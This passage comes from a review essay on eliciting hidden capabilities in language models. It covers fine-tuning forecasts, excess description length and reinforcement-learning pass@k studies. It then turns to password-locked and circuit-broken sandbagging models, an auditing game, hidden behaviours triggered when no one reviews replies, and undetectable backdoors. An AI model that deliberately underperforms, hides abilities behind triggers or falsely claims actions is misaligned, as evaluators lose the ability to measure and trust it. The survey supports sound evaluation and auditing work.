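They then draw the curve as x^p, where x is the position on the logarithmic scale of examples. They set p = (1 − Area) / Area so that the area under the curve equals Area.

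The average task had a similarity of 0.21, which gives an area of 0.42 and a p of 1.36. If the scale runs from 1 to 5,000 examples, the model should recover 80% of its gap with about 1,400. Je and Raffel's estimates of the area were off by an average of 0.086 with low-confidence examples and 0.124 with random ones. An error of 0.086 in either direction would change 1,400 to about 850 or 2,000, so the estimate is good enough for planning a budget but not for ruling a capability in or out.

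A user would train on the estimated number of examples and add more if the result fell short. Reaching 90% of the target this way took an average of one extra training run and 701 unneeded examples. Labeling all 5,000 at the start meant 2,602 unneeded examples, while starting at 50 and adding more took five extra runs. The gradient measure also worked for a Mistral and a Qwen model, but each needed its own fitted line. The method assumes that the model's maximum performance on a task is known, so it is less suited to the case that worries evaluators most, a dangerous task for which nobody knows that maximum.

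### Forecasting larger models by fine-tuning smaller ones

On some tasks, small models score no better than chance, and accuracy starts to rise only in models above a certain size. Researchers call this emergence. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning shifts this threshold toward weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data shifts it further.

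They used copies of the OpenLLaMA models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at different stages of pretraining. They ranked these copies by pretraining loss L, the model's average error in predicting text, and described the scores with a line that is flat and then bends upward:

Score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score by guessing, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the score begins to rise. A weaker model has a higher loss. After fine-tuning on D examples, the bend moves to:

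E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues fitted these formulas to fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models, almost all of which did no better than guessing before fine-tuning. They then set D to the few solved examples in an ordinary prompt, to predict when larger models would succeed without fine-tuning. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. On MMLU and GSM8K, the method worked for models trained with about four times as much computation as the fine-tuned ones, but on tests of common sense and grammar it worked for only about twice as much.

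The forecasts were sensitive to the choice of examples. Snell and colleagues drew two random subsets at each data size. On the common-sense test, the error was 1.56 with one draw alone and 0.035 with the other alone. They also predicted that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, but they couldn't check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

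A small trained prompt, similar to a soft prompt, hardly moved the starting point on MMLU, while a rank-1 LoRA adapter moved it about as far as full fine-tuning. So some models would have the capability under a definition that allows small adapters but not under one that allows only changes to the input. The comparison isn't conclusive, because longer trained prompts made training unstable and might have worked with better tuning. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that further pretraining would have produced or brings out something already in the model.

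Zhao and colleagues' later work on seeds complicates such forecasts, because a sharp bend in one series of models may reflect a gradual rise in the share of seeds that succeed, and another series with the same design could bend elsewhere. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a method that forecasts each run separately. In 30 small models that differed only in their seeds, it predicted when each model would learn to continue repeated sequences, based on when an attention head learned to look at the previous token. The two times were almost perfectly correlated, and the change in the attention head came a median of 975 steps earlier. The method needs a known early sign inside the model, which researchers don't have for most capabilities.

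### Why a curve can start flat

Those small models had developed something useful while their score on the final skill was still low. Strict scoring can also hide progress. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve 0.1% of ten-step problems. At 80% per step it will solve 11%, and at 90% it will solve 35%. Most of the improvement in the steps happens before the final score rises much. But Snell and colleagues still found sudden rises on two tests when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead, so strict scoring isn't the whole explanation.

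Flat starts also occur when a task has many separate pieces. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, compare this with collecting a full set of coupons. Suppose a task has 100 equally common pieces, and each training example teaches one at random. The first example always teaches something new. Once the model has learned 99, only one example in 100 contains the missing piece, so finding it takes 100 more on average. The expected total is:

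100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519

The last ten pieces alone account for 293 of these examples. Whether the curve starts flat depends on how many pieces each test question needs:

| Examples | Pieces learned, on average | Score if a question needs 1 piece | Score if it needs 5 | Chance that the model has all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 63% | 10% | 0% |
| 300 | 95 | 95% | 78% | Under 1% |
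| 519 | 99.5 | 99% | 97% | About 57% |
| 700 | 99.9 | 99.9% | 99.6% | About 91% |

If every question needs all 100 pieces, a tester who stops at 300 examples will see almost no improvement, even though the model has learned 95 pieces. With 700 examples, the model would probably succeed. In real tasks, pieces overlap and some are rarer than others. One example is also rarely enough to learn a piece, so performance could stay flat for much longer.

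*Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) reports that fine-tuning loss also falls slowly while the training set is small and then settles into a steady power law, with the change coming later on harder tasks. *LENSLLM* (2025) offers a theory of when the change happens. Earlier studies mostly missed the slow phase because their smallest training sets had about 100,000 examples. Because of this phase, extending a line through the first few points can badly underestimate what a larger budget would achieve.

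None of this shows that a capability is present. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model with a hidden capability and one without it can have the same score before fine-tuning. They associate the many-pieces pattern with teaching, in which the examples supply what the model lacks. A curve that starts flat and then rises means the model reached the capability within the larger budget. If the curve is still flat at the end of the test, this method didn't reach the capability within the budget tried.

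### Why a curve can rise too soon

An early rise can be just as misleading, because a model often learns the format of an answer before it learns which answer is correct. Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options per question and accepts only a letter, but the released model writes a paragraph and scores 0%. Twenty examples might teach it to give a letter, and guessing would then raise its score to 25%. If full performance is 80%, the model has recovered 31% of the gap without learning anything about the subject. It can gain a little more by learning which answers are common. Snell and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer in the GSM8K training set scores 2.6% on GSM8K.

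Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or converting all answers to one format before scoring. Testers can also start the curve at the score expected from guessing, or at the score from a prompt that already gets the format right. As a further check, they can fine-tune a copy of the model on the same questions with the answers shuffled, which teaches the format but nothing useful about the subject.

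However, learning the format alone can't raise the score much above guessing. If 20 examples raise a four-option score from 0% to 70%, they are unlikely to have taught the model the subject. The model probably already had the knowledge, and the format had kept its score low.

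## Telling a capability drawn out from a capability taught

The Codex definition allows only techniques that use latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities". For every result, a tester must therefore decide whether fine-tuning drew out the capability or taught it, and most results are less clear than a jump from 0% to 70% after 20 examples. The answer depends on whether the model already had the capability, which is what the tester is trying to find out. The definition is circular unless testers can tell elicitation from teaching without assuming the answer.

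Dropping the phrase and limiting only the amount of training would avoid the circularity, but a model would then again count as already able to recite any telephone number it could learn from one example. The alternative is to find independent evidence of what the training added.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model learns from its training examples, in bits. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of q before training on an example, its loss on that example is −log₂ q bits. On a four-option question, a model that gives each option equal probability has a loss of 2 bits, while one that gives the correct answer a probability of 87% has a loss of 0.2 bits.

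Excess description length, or EDL, adds up the loss on each of n examples just before the model learns from it. It then subtracts the bits that the finished model would need for n new examples:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n × L_test(θ*)

Here θ_{i−1} stands for the weights after i − 1 examples, ℓ is the loss on question x_i with answer y_i, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new questions.

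Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who each have a copy of the same model and the same questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, so an answer to which the model assigns a high probability takes few bits. They both train their copies on it, and she sends the next. By the end Bob has the same fine-tuned model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights. Even the finished model can't predict the answers perfectly, so some of the bits would always have been necessary. The EDL is the number of remaining bits, which went into improving the model.

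Suppose someone fine-tunes two models on the same 1,000 four-option questions, and both finish with a test loss of 0.2 bits. The first model has a loss of 2.0 on the first example, 0.3 on the second and 0.2 on the rest. The second model's loss falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.2 over the whole set, so it averages 1.1.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to send the 1,000 answers | 201.9 | About 1,100 |
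| Bits the finished model needs for 1,000 new answers | 200 | 200 |
| EDL | 1.9 | About 900 |

Both models perform at chance before training and equally well after it, so those scores don't distinguish them. But the second needed more than 450 times as much information from the examples, probably because the first could already answer such questions and only had to learn what the task was.

One example can be enough to show a model which task the user wants. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct replies to "What is 2 + 2?". A pretrained model may be able to give any of them but have no information about which kind the user wants. If it assigns equal probability to 16 rules for how to reply, and each rule gives a different reply to the example, then the correct reply takes 4 bits to send and eliminates the other 15 rules. Those 4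 bits improve the model's answers to every later question.

Donoway and colleagues also hold that a single yes-or-no answer can provide more than one bit about which rule applies, which is true only when the answer is a surprise. If the model had given "yes" a probability of 1 in 1,024, learning that "yes" is correct provides 10 bits. On average, a yes-or-no answer can't provide more than one bit.

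### What the number can and can't show

A useful measure shouldn't count memorization. Suppose the answers to the 1,000 questions are random. Each takes 2 bits to send, and a new random answer will still take at least 2 bits however long the model trains, so the EDL is at most 2,000 − 2,000 = 0. It would be negative if training made the model confident in patterns that don't exist. When Donoway and colleagues shuffled the labels in real training sets, the EDL fell to nearly zero, which is good evidence that a positive EDL reflects something that applies to new questions. For the same reason, EDL doesn't count isolated facts, since learning 100 people's telephone numbers doesn't help a model with anyone else's.

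A low EDL suggests elicitation only when the task would take a lot of information to learn from scratch. If the correct answer on a multiple-choice test is always B, a few examples will teach this to almost any model, and the EDL will be only a few bits.

A high EDL doesn't always mean the capability was taught either, because EDL depends on the training algorithm. If a higher learning rate made the second model's loss reach 0.2 after 500 examples instead of 1,000, its EDL would fall to about 450. Batch size also matters, because the model sees a whole batch before it updates its weights. If the first model's losses of 2.0 and 0.3 applied to its first two batches of 32 examples, its EDL would be 60.8 bits instead of 1.9. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, since some algorithms extract information more efficiently than others, and they advise keeping the algorithm fixed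 in comparisons. A badly chosen learning rate could still make a model that has a capability look like one that lacks it.

Small EDLs are also hard to measure when the training set is large. If a tester estimated the first model's test loss as 0.19 instead of 0.20, the error of 0.01 would be multiplied by the 1,000 training examples, raising the EDL from 1.9 to 11.9.

### Controlling what the model knew

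*Bits That Count* (2026) reports experiments with EDL on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models included Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

Elicitation and teaching also produced different patterns as the training set grew. When a model already had the capability, the EDL per token fell from the start, because each further example added less than the one before. The EDL per token rose at first for a model that lacked the capability, as one would expect of a task with many separate pieces.

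Comparing the patterns could still be circular, because someone must first decide which tasks count as elicitation. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with operators, and then measured the EDL on a target task. Donoway and colleagues report that this turned a teaching task into an elicitation task, lowering the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changing the pattern to the one for elicitation. Because the researchers knew these models had the skill, the experiments show that EDL responds to prior knowledge.

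They don't show that every task falls into one group or the other. A factor of 10 to 100 is large, but a model that had learned half of a skill would presumably fall somewhere in between.

LoRA also began to do worse than full fine-tuning at different thresholds, about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. If eliciting a capability took 100 bits, an adapter would need about 1,000 to 10,000 parameters, while teaching one that took a million bits could need up to a million. Both totals are invented, but the elicitation estimate is compatible with the thousands to tens of thousands of parameters that recovered 95% of the gap in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. Donoway and colleagues have no theory that explains the thresholds.

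### Fine-tuning with too few parameters to teach

EDL doesn't set a standard for what counts as low, but a control can provide one. Kane, Jiao and colleagues used controls in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) to look for behaviours that a model shows only in circumstances a tester may not think of. They fine-tuned the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, but let training change only a random share of the parameters. If the model already tends to behave that way, changing a small share should be enough to bring the behaviour out.

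They divide the behaviour score after this limited training by the score after training all the parameters. A result of 1 means the limited training worked just as well.

For one set of tests, the researchers built five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehave only when their instructions say that nobody will review their replies. One fails to mention obvious dangers, for example, and another approves of faulty reasoning. Each had a control model that never misbehaves. None of the ten kinds of prompt attack they tried distinguished these models from their controls. They then trained 5% of the parameters on 450 examples that did not mention whether anyone would review the replies. After this training, each of the five models showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than its control did.

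In other tests, the model stayed the same and the behaviour varied. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run any. An earlier automated search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of an adapter's parameters gave a result of 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the two control behaviours. Similarly, Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress in long conversations, needed fewer trained parameters to learn to do so than to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence.

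Models with and without the tendency score alike when training can change very few parameters or all of them. With very few, no model learns the behaviour and every score stays near zero. With all of them, training can teach the behaviour even to a model that never had the tendency, so every score is high. For most of the five Qwen3-8B models, the gap was widest when training could change 3% to 10% of the parameters, but for the one that leaves tasks unfinished, it was widest at 10% to 50%. A tester who doesn't know the answer in advance would have to try several percentages.

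These results measure tendencies rather than capabilities. Qwen can presumably write an angry reply for a character in a story, so the score of 0.00 doesn't mean it lacks the ability. Its safety training may also have made it resist anger and drug advice more than false claims about code, which would widen the gap for a different reason. The comparisons between models are less affected by this problem, because the model and its control learn the same behaviour.

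Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, and they give no rates for false alarms or missed behaviours. A tester also needs to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it. In one experiment at 5%, even the model with a hidden tendency to leave tasks unfinished had trouble learning to leave them unfinished, so an auditor could easily have missed the tendency.

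### More attempts by the original model

EDL applies to supervised fine-tuning, where each example has an answer to predict. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a checker marks them right or wrong. Researchers have therefore asked whether the trained model solves any problems that the original couldn't solve if given more attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models' performance on mathematics, code and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. It uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead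 at k = 128.

An invented test with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on A, but it no longer finds the occasional correct solution to B. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly makes solutions the model could already produce more likely. But they found that distillation can add reasoning patterns from a stronger model, which agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' steering results.

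A model given many attempts may also guess some answers correctly. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school math problems the models had solved. The original model had solved 25 problems in less than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them it had given at least one valid solution. This is good evidence that most of those successes were not guesses, though the sample was small.

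A definition of capability has to limit the number of attempts as well as the size of any change to the weights. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's boundary as the set of problems it could solve at least once with unlimited attempts. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so by this definition an untrained network could solve every problem whose solution fits within its output limit. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on 128 or 1,024 attempts being feasible.

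*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the original model finished all eight attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. Requiring it to finish is sensible, because a model can also fail by running out of tokens. But a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem would fail eight times in a row 66% of the time, so the test could still count some existing ability as new. Even so, the paper concludes that reinforcement learning rarely extends what a model can solve.

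### Rewards with little or nothing to teach

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so if training with one raised a model's math score, the reward couldn't have taught it the mathematics. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with no reward at all. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single problem, training it only to make its outputs more varied, and its score on 500 competition problems rose by 27.4 points.

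Their main result supports the same conclusion. The training problem asked for a wind speed, and the original model could already do nearly all of it. In 128 attempts, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70, which is more accurate than the 12.8 that the checker accepted. Within 100 training steps, the model got the problem right almost every time, but its average score on six tests rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. It improved at algebra and number theory, which a single problem with a slightly wrong answer can't have taught it.

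Much of the improvement may be in how the model formats its answers. Wang and colleagues found that for some training problems the gain came mainly from better formatting, which also explained a large part of the gain from training on 1,209 problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) likewise attributes most of the effect of short training to format. In a test of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training corrected the answers to 29 school math problems, all of which the original model solved within 64 attempts. But the paper also reports a modest gain in reasoning from longer training. These small Qwen models were trained on a great deal of mathematics, so they are poor evidence about what reinforcement learning does when a model knows much less.

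### Problems that the original model almost never solves

A common form of reinforcement learning has the model try each problem several times and compares the attempts. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain, each attempt receives an advantage, which determines whether training makes it likelier or less likely:

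Advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training code adds a tiny number to the denominator of the advantage to avoid dividing by zero. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it on each attempt, a group of eight attempts will include a success only 0.8% of the time.

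Cai and colleagues had a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems at or beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, continued with reinforcement learning, and did this three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method clearly extended what the models could solve, but some of the new reasoning may have come from the stronger model, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can do this.

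Other work suggests that reinforcement learning adds solutions that average scores don't show. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems during training. The model became able to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving others it had solved before. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's level on two difficult tests. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem will fail eight times in a row 85% of the time, so the model could probably already solve many of these problems occasionally.

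Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) make the clearest case for new abilities in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model to rewrite strings by known rules. One rule turned "ae" into "c" and another turned "bc" into "a", so the model could reduce "bae" to "a" in two steps. They then gave it strings that took too many steps to fit within its 256-token limit, and rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol.

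On the 32 hardest test problems, the original model never succeeded in 1,024 attempts at each, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 1 in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, going straight from "bae" to "a", and it reused these shortcuts on other problems. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check that the shortcuts were valid.

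They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and logic circuits. After initial fine-tuning on single steps, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits short enough for its limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. Every success used at least one valid shortcut. The model also used one kind of shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, although no demonstration had shown it and no training problem had required it.

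This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures that a model rarely produced before. But the original model might have solved many of the same problems one step at a time if it had a longer limit. Training enabled it to solve them within the same amount of computation.

The new procedures also depended on pretraining. Shortcuts appeared when the pretraining data included long chains of reductions, but not when it included about as many reductions scattered among other steps.

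### Knowing the parts but not the whole

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities depends on what the model could do beforehand. Qu distinguishes whether a model ever produces a complete solution from whether it can carry out each part separately. If it can do both, training mainly makes success more likely. If it can carry out the parts but never combines them, it has to learn to combine them. If it can't carry out one of the parts, someone may have to teach it that part.

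To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Together they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, with both kinds included. These are some of the results, with 150 test problems and the same reinforcement learning for every model:

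| Model | Training before reinforcement learning | Pass@1 before | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | One operation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Both, separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Both, plus 100 combinations | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| | Both, plus 300 combinations | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Both, separately | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

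Qwen could do each operation perfectly but learned nothing from reinforcement learning until it had seen some combinations. Gemma started with the same test scores but improved a great deal. Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. Those rare successes probably allowed it to learn.

Two models can therefore both have a pass@64 of zero yet respond very differently to the same training. The test scores didn't reveal this difference, so a tester should also look for rare successes on the training problems. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that testing the parts improves predictions beyond looking at complete solutions. The experiments also used small models and artificial tasks. But the results help explain how both sides of the dispute can be right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond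 Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, similarly attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the original model already suited the task.

### Two kinds of learning or one scale

The best evidence that elicitation and teaching are distinct is that EDL per token falls from the start in elicitation but rises at first in teaching. Extreme cases are also easy to tell apart. A single problem about wind can't have taught a model most of competition mathematics, so training on it must have mostly drawn out what the model already knew. A model has to be taught a telephone number drawn at random after pretraining, because the number can't have been in its weights.

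The cases in between seem to lie on a scale, with no obvious number of missing pieces at which elicitation becomes teaching. In the earlier task with 100 separate pieces, the average number of examples needed is about 519 for a model that lacks all of them, 450 for one that lacks 50, 293 for one that lacks 10, and 100 for one that lacks a single piece.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities by improving the steps from which a model builds longer solutions. On one of the earlier ten-step problems, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. For a model that gets each step right 20% of the time, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. Training either model to 90% per step raises its chance of success on a single attempt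 to 35%. By the pass@1,024 measure, the training probably made an existing solution more likely in the first model and created a new one in the second, even though it made the steps more reliable in both.

On balance, the evidence favors treating the difference between drawing out a capability and teaching one as a scale with clear ends. There is probably more than one such scale, since a model can know every part of a task and still be unable to combine them. A single training run can also draw out arithmetic the model already knew while teaching it a shortcut. EDL makes the Codex definition less circular, because a tester can measure EDL without first deciding whether the model had the capability. But someone still has to choose the limit. A limit of 100 bits would count the first invented model as having the capability and the second as lacking it, and a model that needed 150 bits would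 pass or fail depending on the limit chosen.

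## When an unlocking change exists but nobody finds it

People who agree on a limit of 200 bits can still disagree about whether a model has a capability, because "can be unlocked" can mean either that an unlocking change exists or that someone could find it. Suppose a model answers chemistry questions badly unless its prompt contains a password of ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536. The password takes 160 bits to write down, so a change within the limit exists. But there are about 1.5 × 10^48 such passwords, and someone trying a billion per second would take more than 10^31 years on average to guess the right one.

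On the existence reading, the model has the capability because a change that works exists, whether or not anyone knows what it is. On the findability reading, it has the capability only if someone with limited means would probably find such a change:

Pr[F(M, r) returns an allowed change a with cost(a) ≤ b and score_T(a(M)) ≥ δ] ≥ p

Here F is a search method, r is the resources available to the searcher, and p is the required chance of success. The findability reading is stricter than the existence reading, because a change can exist without anyone being able to find it. Task complexity follows the existence reading, because it depends on the shortest program that works, even if nobody could write it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) also follow it in *Exploration Hacking* when they suggest calling a capability latent if the model would succeed with a similar prompt or slightly different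 weights. Defining capability as the best score a particular actor could get follows the findability reading. The Codex wording fits either reading.

### Models locked with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that the capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt. Under this definition, a model doesn't possess a skill that appears only after fine-tuning.

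Researchers wanted to know when fine-tuning reveals a hidden capability, but they knew of few natural examples, so they made their own. They fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both the start and the end of the prompt. Most of the training examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby", so that the model would learn to respond only to the right one.

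Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to unlock the models without the password. For programming, mathematics and explaining bugs in code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the scores above Llama's own but not to the level reached with the password, however many they used. This shortfall matters for skills at which a model is better than any person, since nobody could write good demonstrations of them.

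Fine-tuning on one subject also unlocked performance on others. Greenblatt and colleagues locked some models with a different password for each subject, then fine-tuned them on 512 demonstrations from a single subject. Performance on the other subjects usually rose about as much as it did after fine-tuning on a mixture of all subjects, though results varied on multiple-choice questions. The locks with several passwords were weaker to begin with, which may have helped.

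Reinforcement learning worked only when the locked model sometimes succeeded. In one method, the model made 640 attempts and trained on the best 64 in each of 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining bugs. It worked much less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which almost never solved the problems. Training on a few mediocre demonstrations before reinforcement learning often helped.

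Because fine-tuning created these locks, they might be unusually easy to remove. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models (18 million parameters) with the lock from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, but still not many.

The two readings lead to different conclusions about a password-locked model for someone who can only type prompts. But anyone with the weights and one good programming solution can probably unlock the model's programming skill, so the two readings lead to the same conclusion for them.

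### A stronger lock

*The Elicitation Game* introduced a lock that is harder to open. It adds circuit breaking, which trains the model's hidden states, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could still bring out the full capability of models with either kind of lock, but steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken models.

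Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, later tested both kinds of locked model again. These are the percentages of multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly without the password:

| Method | Password-locked, pretrained | Password-locked, post-trained | Circuit-broken, pretrained | Circuit-broken, post-trained |
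|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

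No method was best on all four models. A tester who tried only solved examples would have concluded that the pretrained circuit-broken model did little better than guessing, but writing the first few words of its reply raised its score to 60.8%.

Fine-tuning did badly on the password-locked models, even though *The Elicitation Game* recommends it as the best method. This may be because Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main comparison of fine-tuning methods, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The results also varied widely between runs. Full fine-tuning of the pretrained password-locked model averaged 28.2% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 17.1 points.

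The last row of the table shows Niyigaba and colleagues' own method. They looked for attention heads whose activity became less closely linked to that of related heads when the model underperformed, then trained a few numbers to adjust those heads. They chose the heads by comparing how the locked model behaved ordinarily with how it behaved when they had written the start of its reply. This didn't require the password, so it is a fair test of what an outsider could find.

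### Searching without knowing what is there

Testers usually don't know whether a model is deliberately underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a contest organized by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which ones were underperforming on purpose.

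Two of the five did, both of them Llama models with 70 billion parameters that imitated one with 8 billion. Cedar imitated the smaller model on many tasks unless its input began with a string of reserved tokens that don't occur in ordinary text. Oak did so only on hacking puzzles. Its password was a tool description indented by two spaces instead of the usual four, and it did better when given that version.

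In 160 person-hours without training the models, the testers judged one of the five correctly. They were confident that only Cedar was fit to release. Their prompts had raised Cedar's scores by less than those of some honest models. The right indentation raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 13 points. Prompting raised it by 8, but honest models showed similar gains on other tasks. The indentation change was only two spaces, and skilled people could have searched for weeks without thinking of it.

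Training was much more effective. The testers fine-tuned Cedar on one correct solution by a Claude model, repeated many times, and its score on that task rose above what it achieved with the password. They ran out of time to do the same for Oak, but in a later test, training raised its hacking score by about 35 points. The lock had lowered that score by only 13 points, so training on the example must have done more than undo the lock. The gains are somewhat inflated because the testers kept whichever version from training scored highest on the test.

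But the example had to come from the right task. Cedar improved at hacking after training on a science question, but training on other tasks didn't improve Oak's hacking. Oak already did its best on most other tasks, so there was no underperformance for training on them to correct. This limits how far we can generalize the transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues found, because their models were also underperforming in the subjects used for training. Training Cedar and Oak to stop refusing harmful requests didn't unlock either model, although it had worked in earlier studies of locked models.

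### How exact a trained lock is

Guessing an exact random password is hopeless, but a trained lock may also open for other prompts. In *The Elicitation Game* and the later tests, solved examples that contained no password opened several locks. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes similar weaknesses in a lock on a behavior, giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. Close misspellings of the password opened the lock in a Qwen model, and almost any variant opened it in a Gemma model. In an OLMo model, the instruction that normally came with the password opened the lock on its own.

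The number of prompts that work matters as much as the length of the shortest one. If one in a million of the prompts a tester might try unlocks the capability, the tester would probably find a working prompt within a few million random tries, which is expensive but possible.

Some small unlocking changes are easy to find only for someone who already knows how to unlock the model. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) edited the hidden states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters along a single direction at a single layer. This restored the locked capability in 28 of 33 runs, with locks made by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The median recovery was 96% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores.

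To find the direction, Tan and colleagues compared the model's hidden states with the lock on and off for 40 questions, which required knowing how to turn the lock off. Their result is strong evidence that a small change exists but much weaker evidence that an outsider would find one. No edit at a single layer unlocked circuit-broken models, but inserting the internal signals that the password normally produces did. The exact wording of the password made surprisingly little difference.

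### Locks that no feasible search can open

Cryptography can in theory produce a lock without such weaknesses. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how whoever trains a classifier, such as one that approves or rejects loans, can add a hidden backdoor that lets people with a secret key change its decisions.

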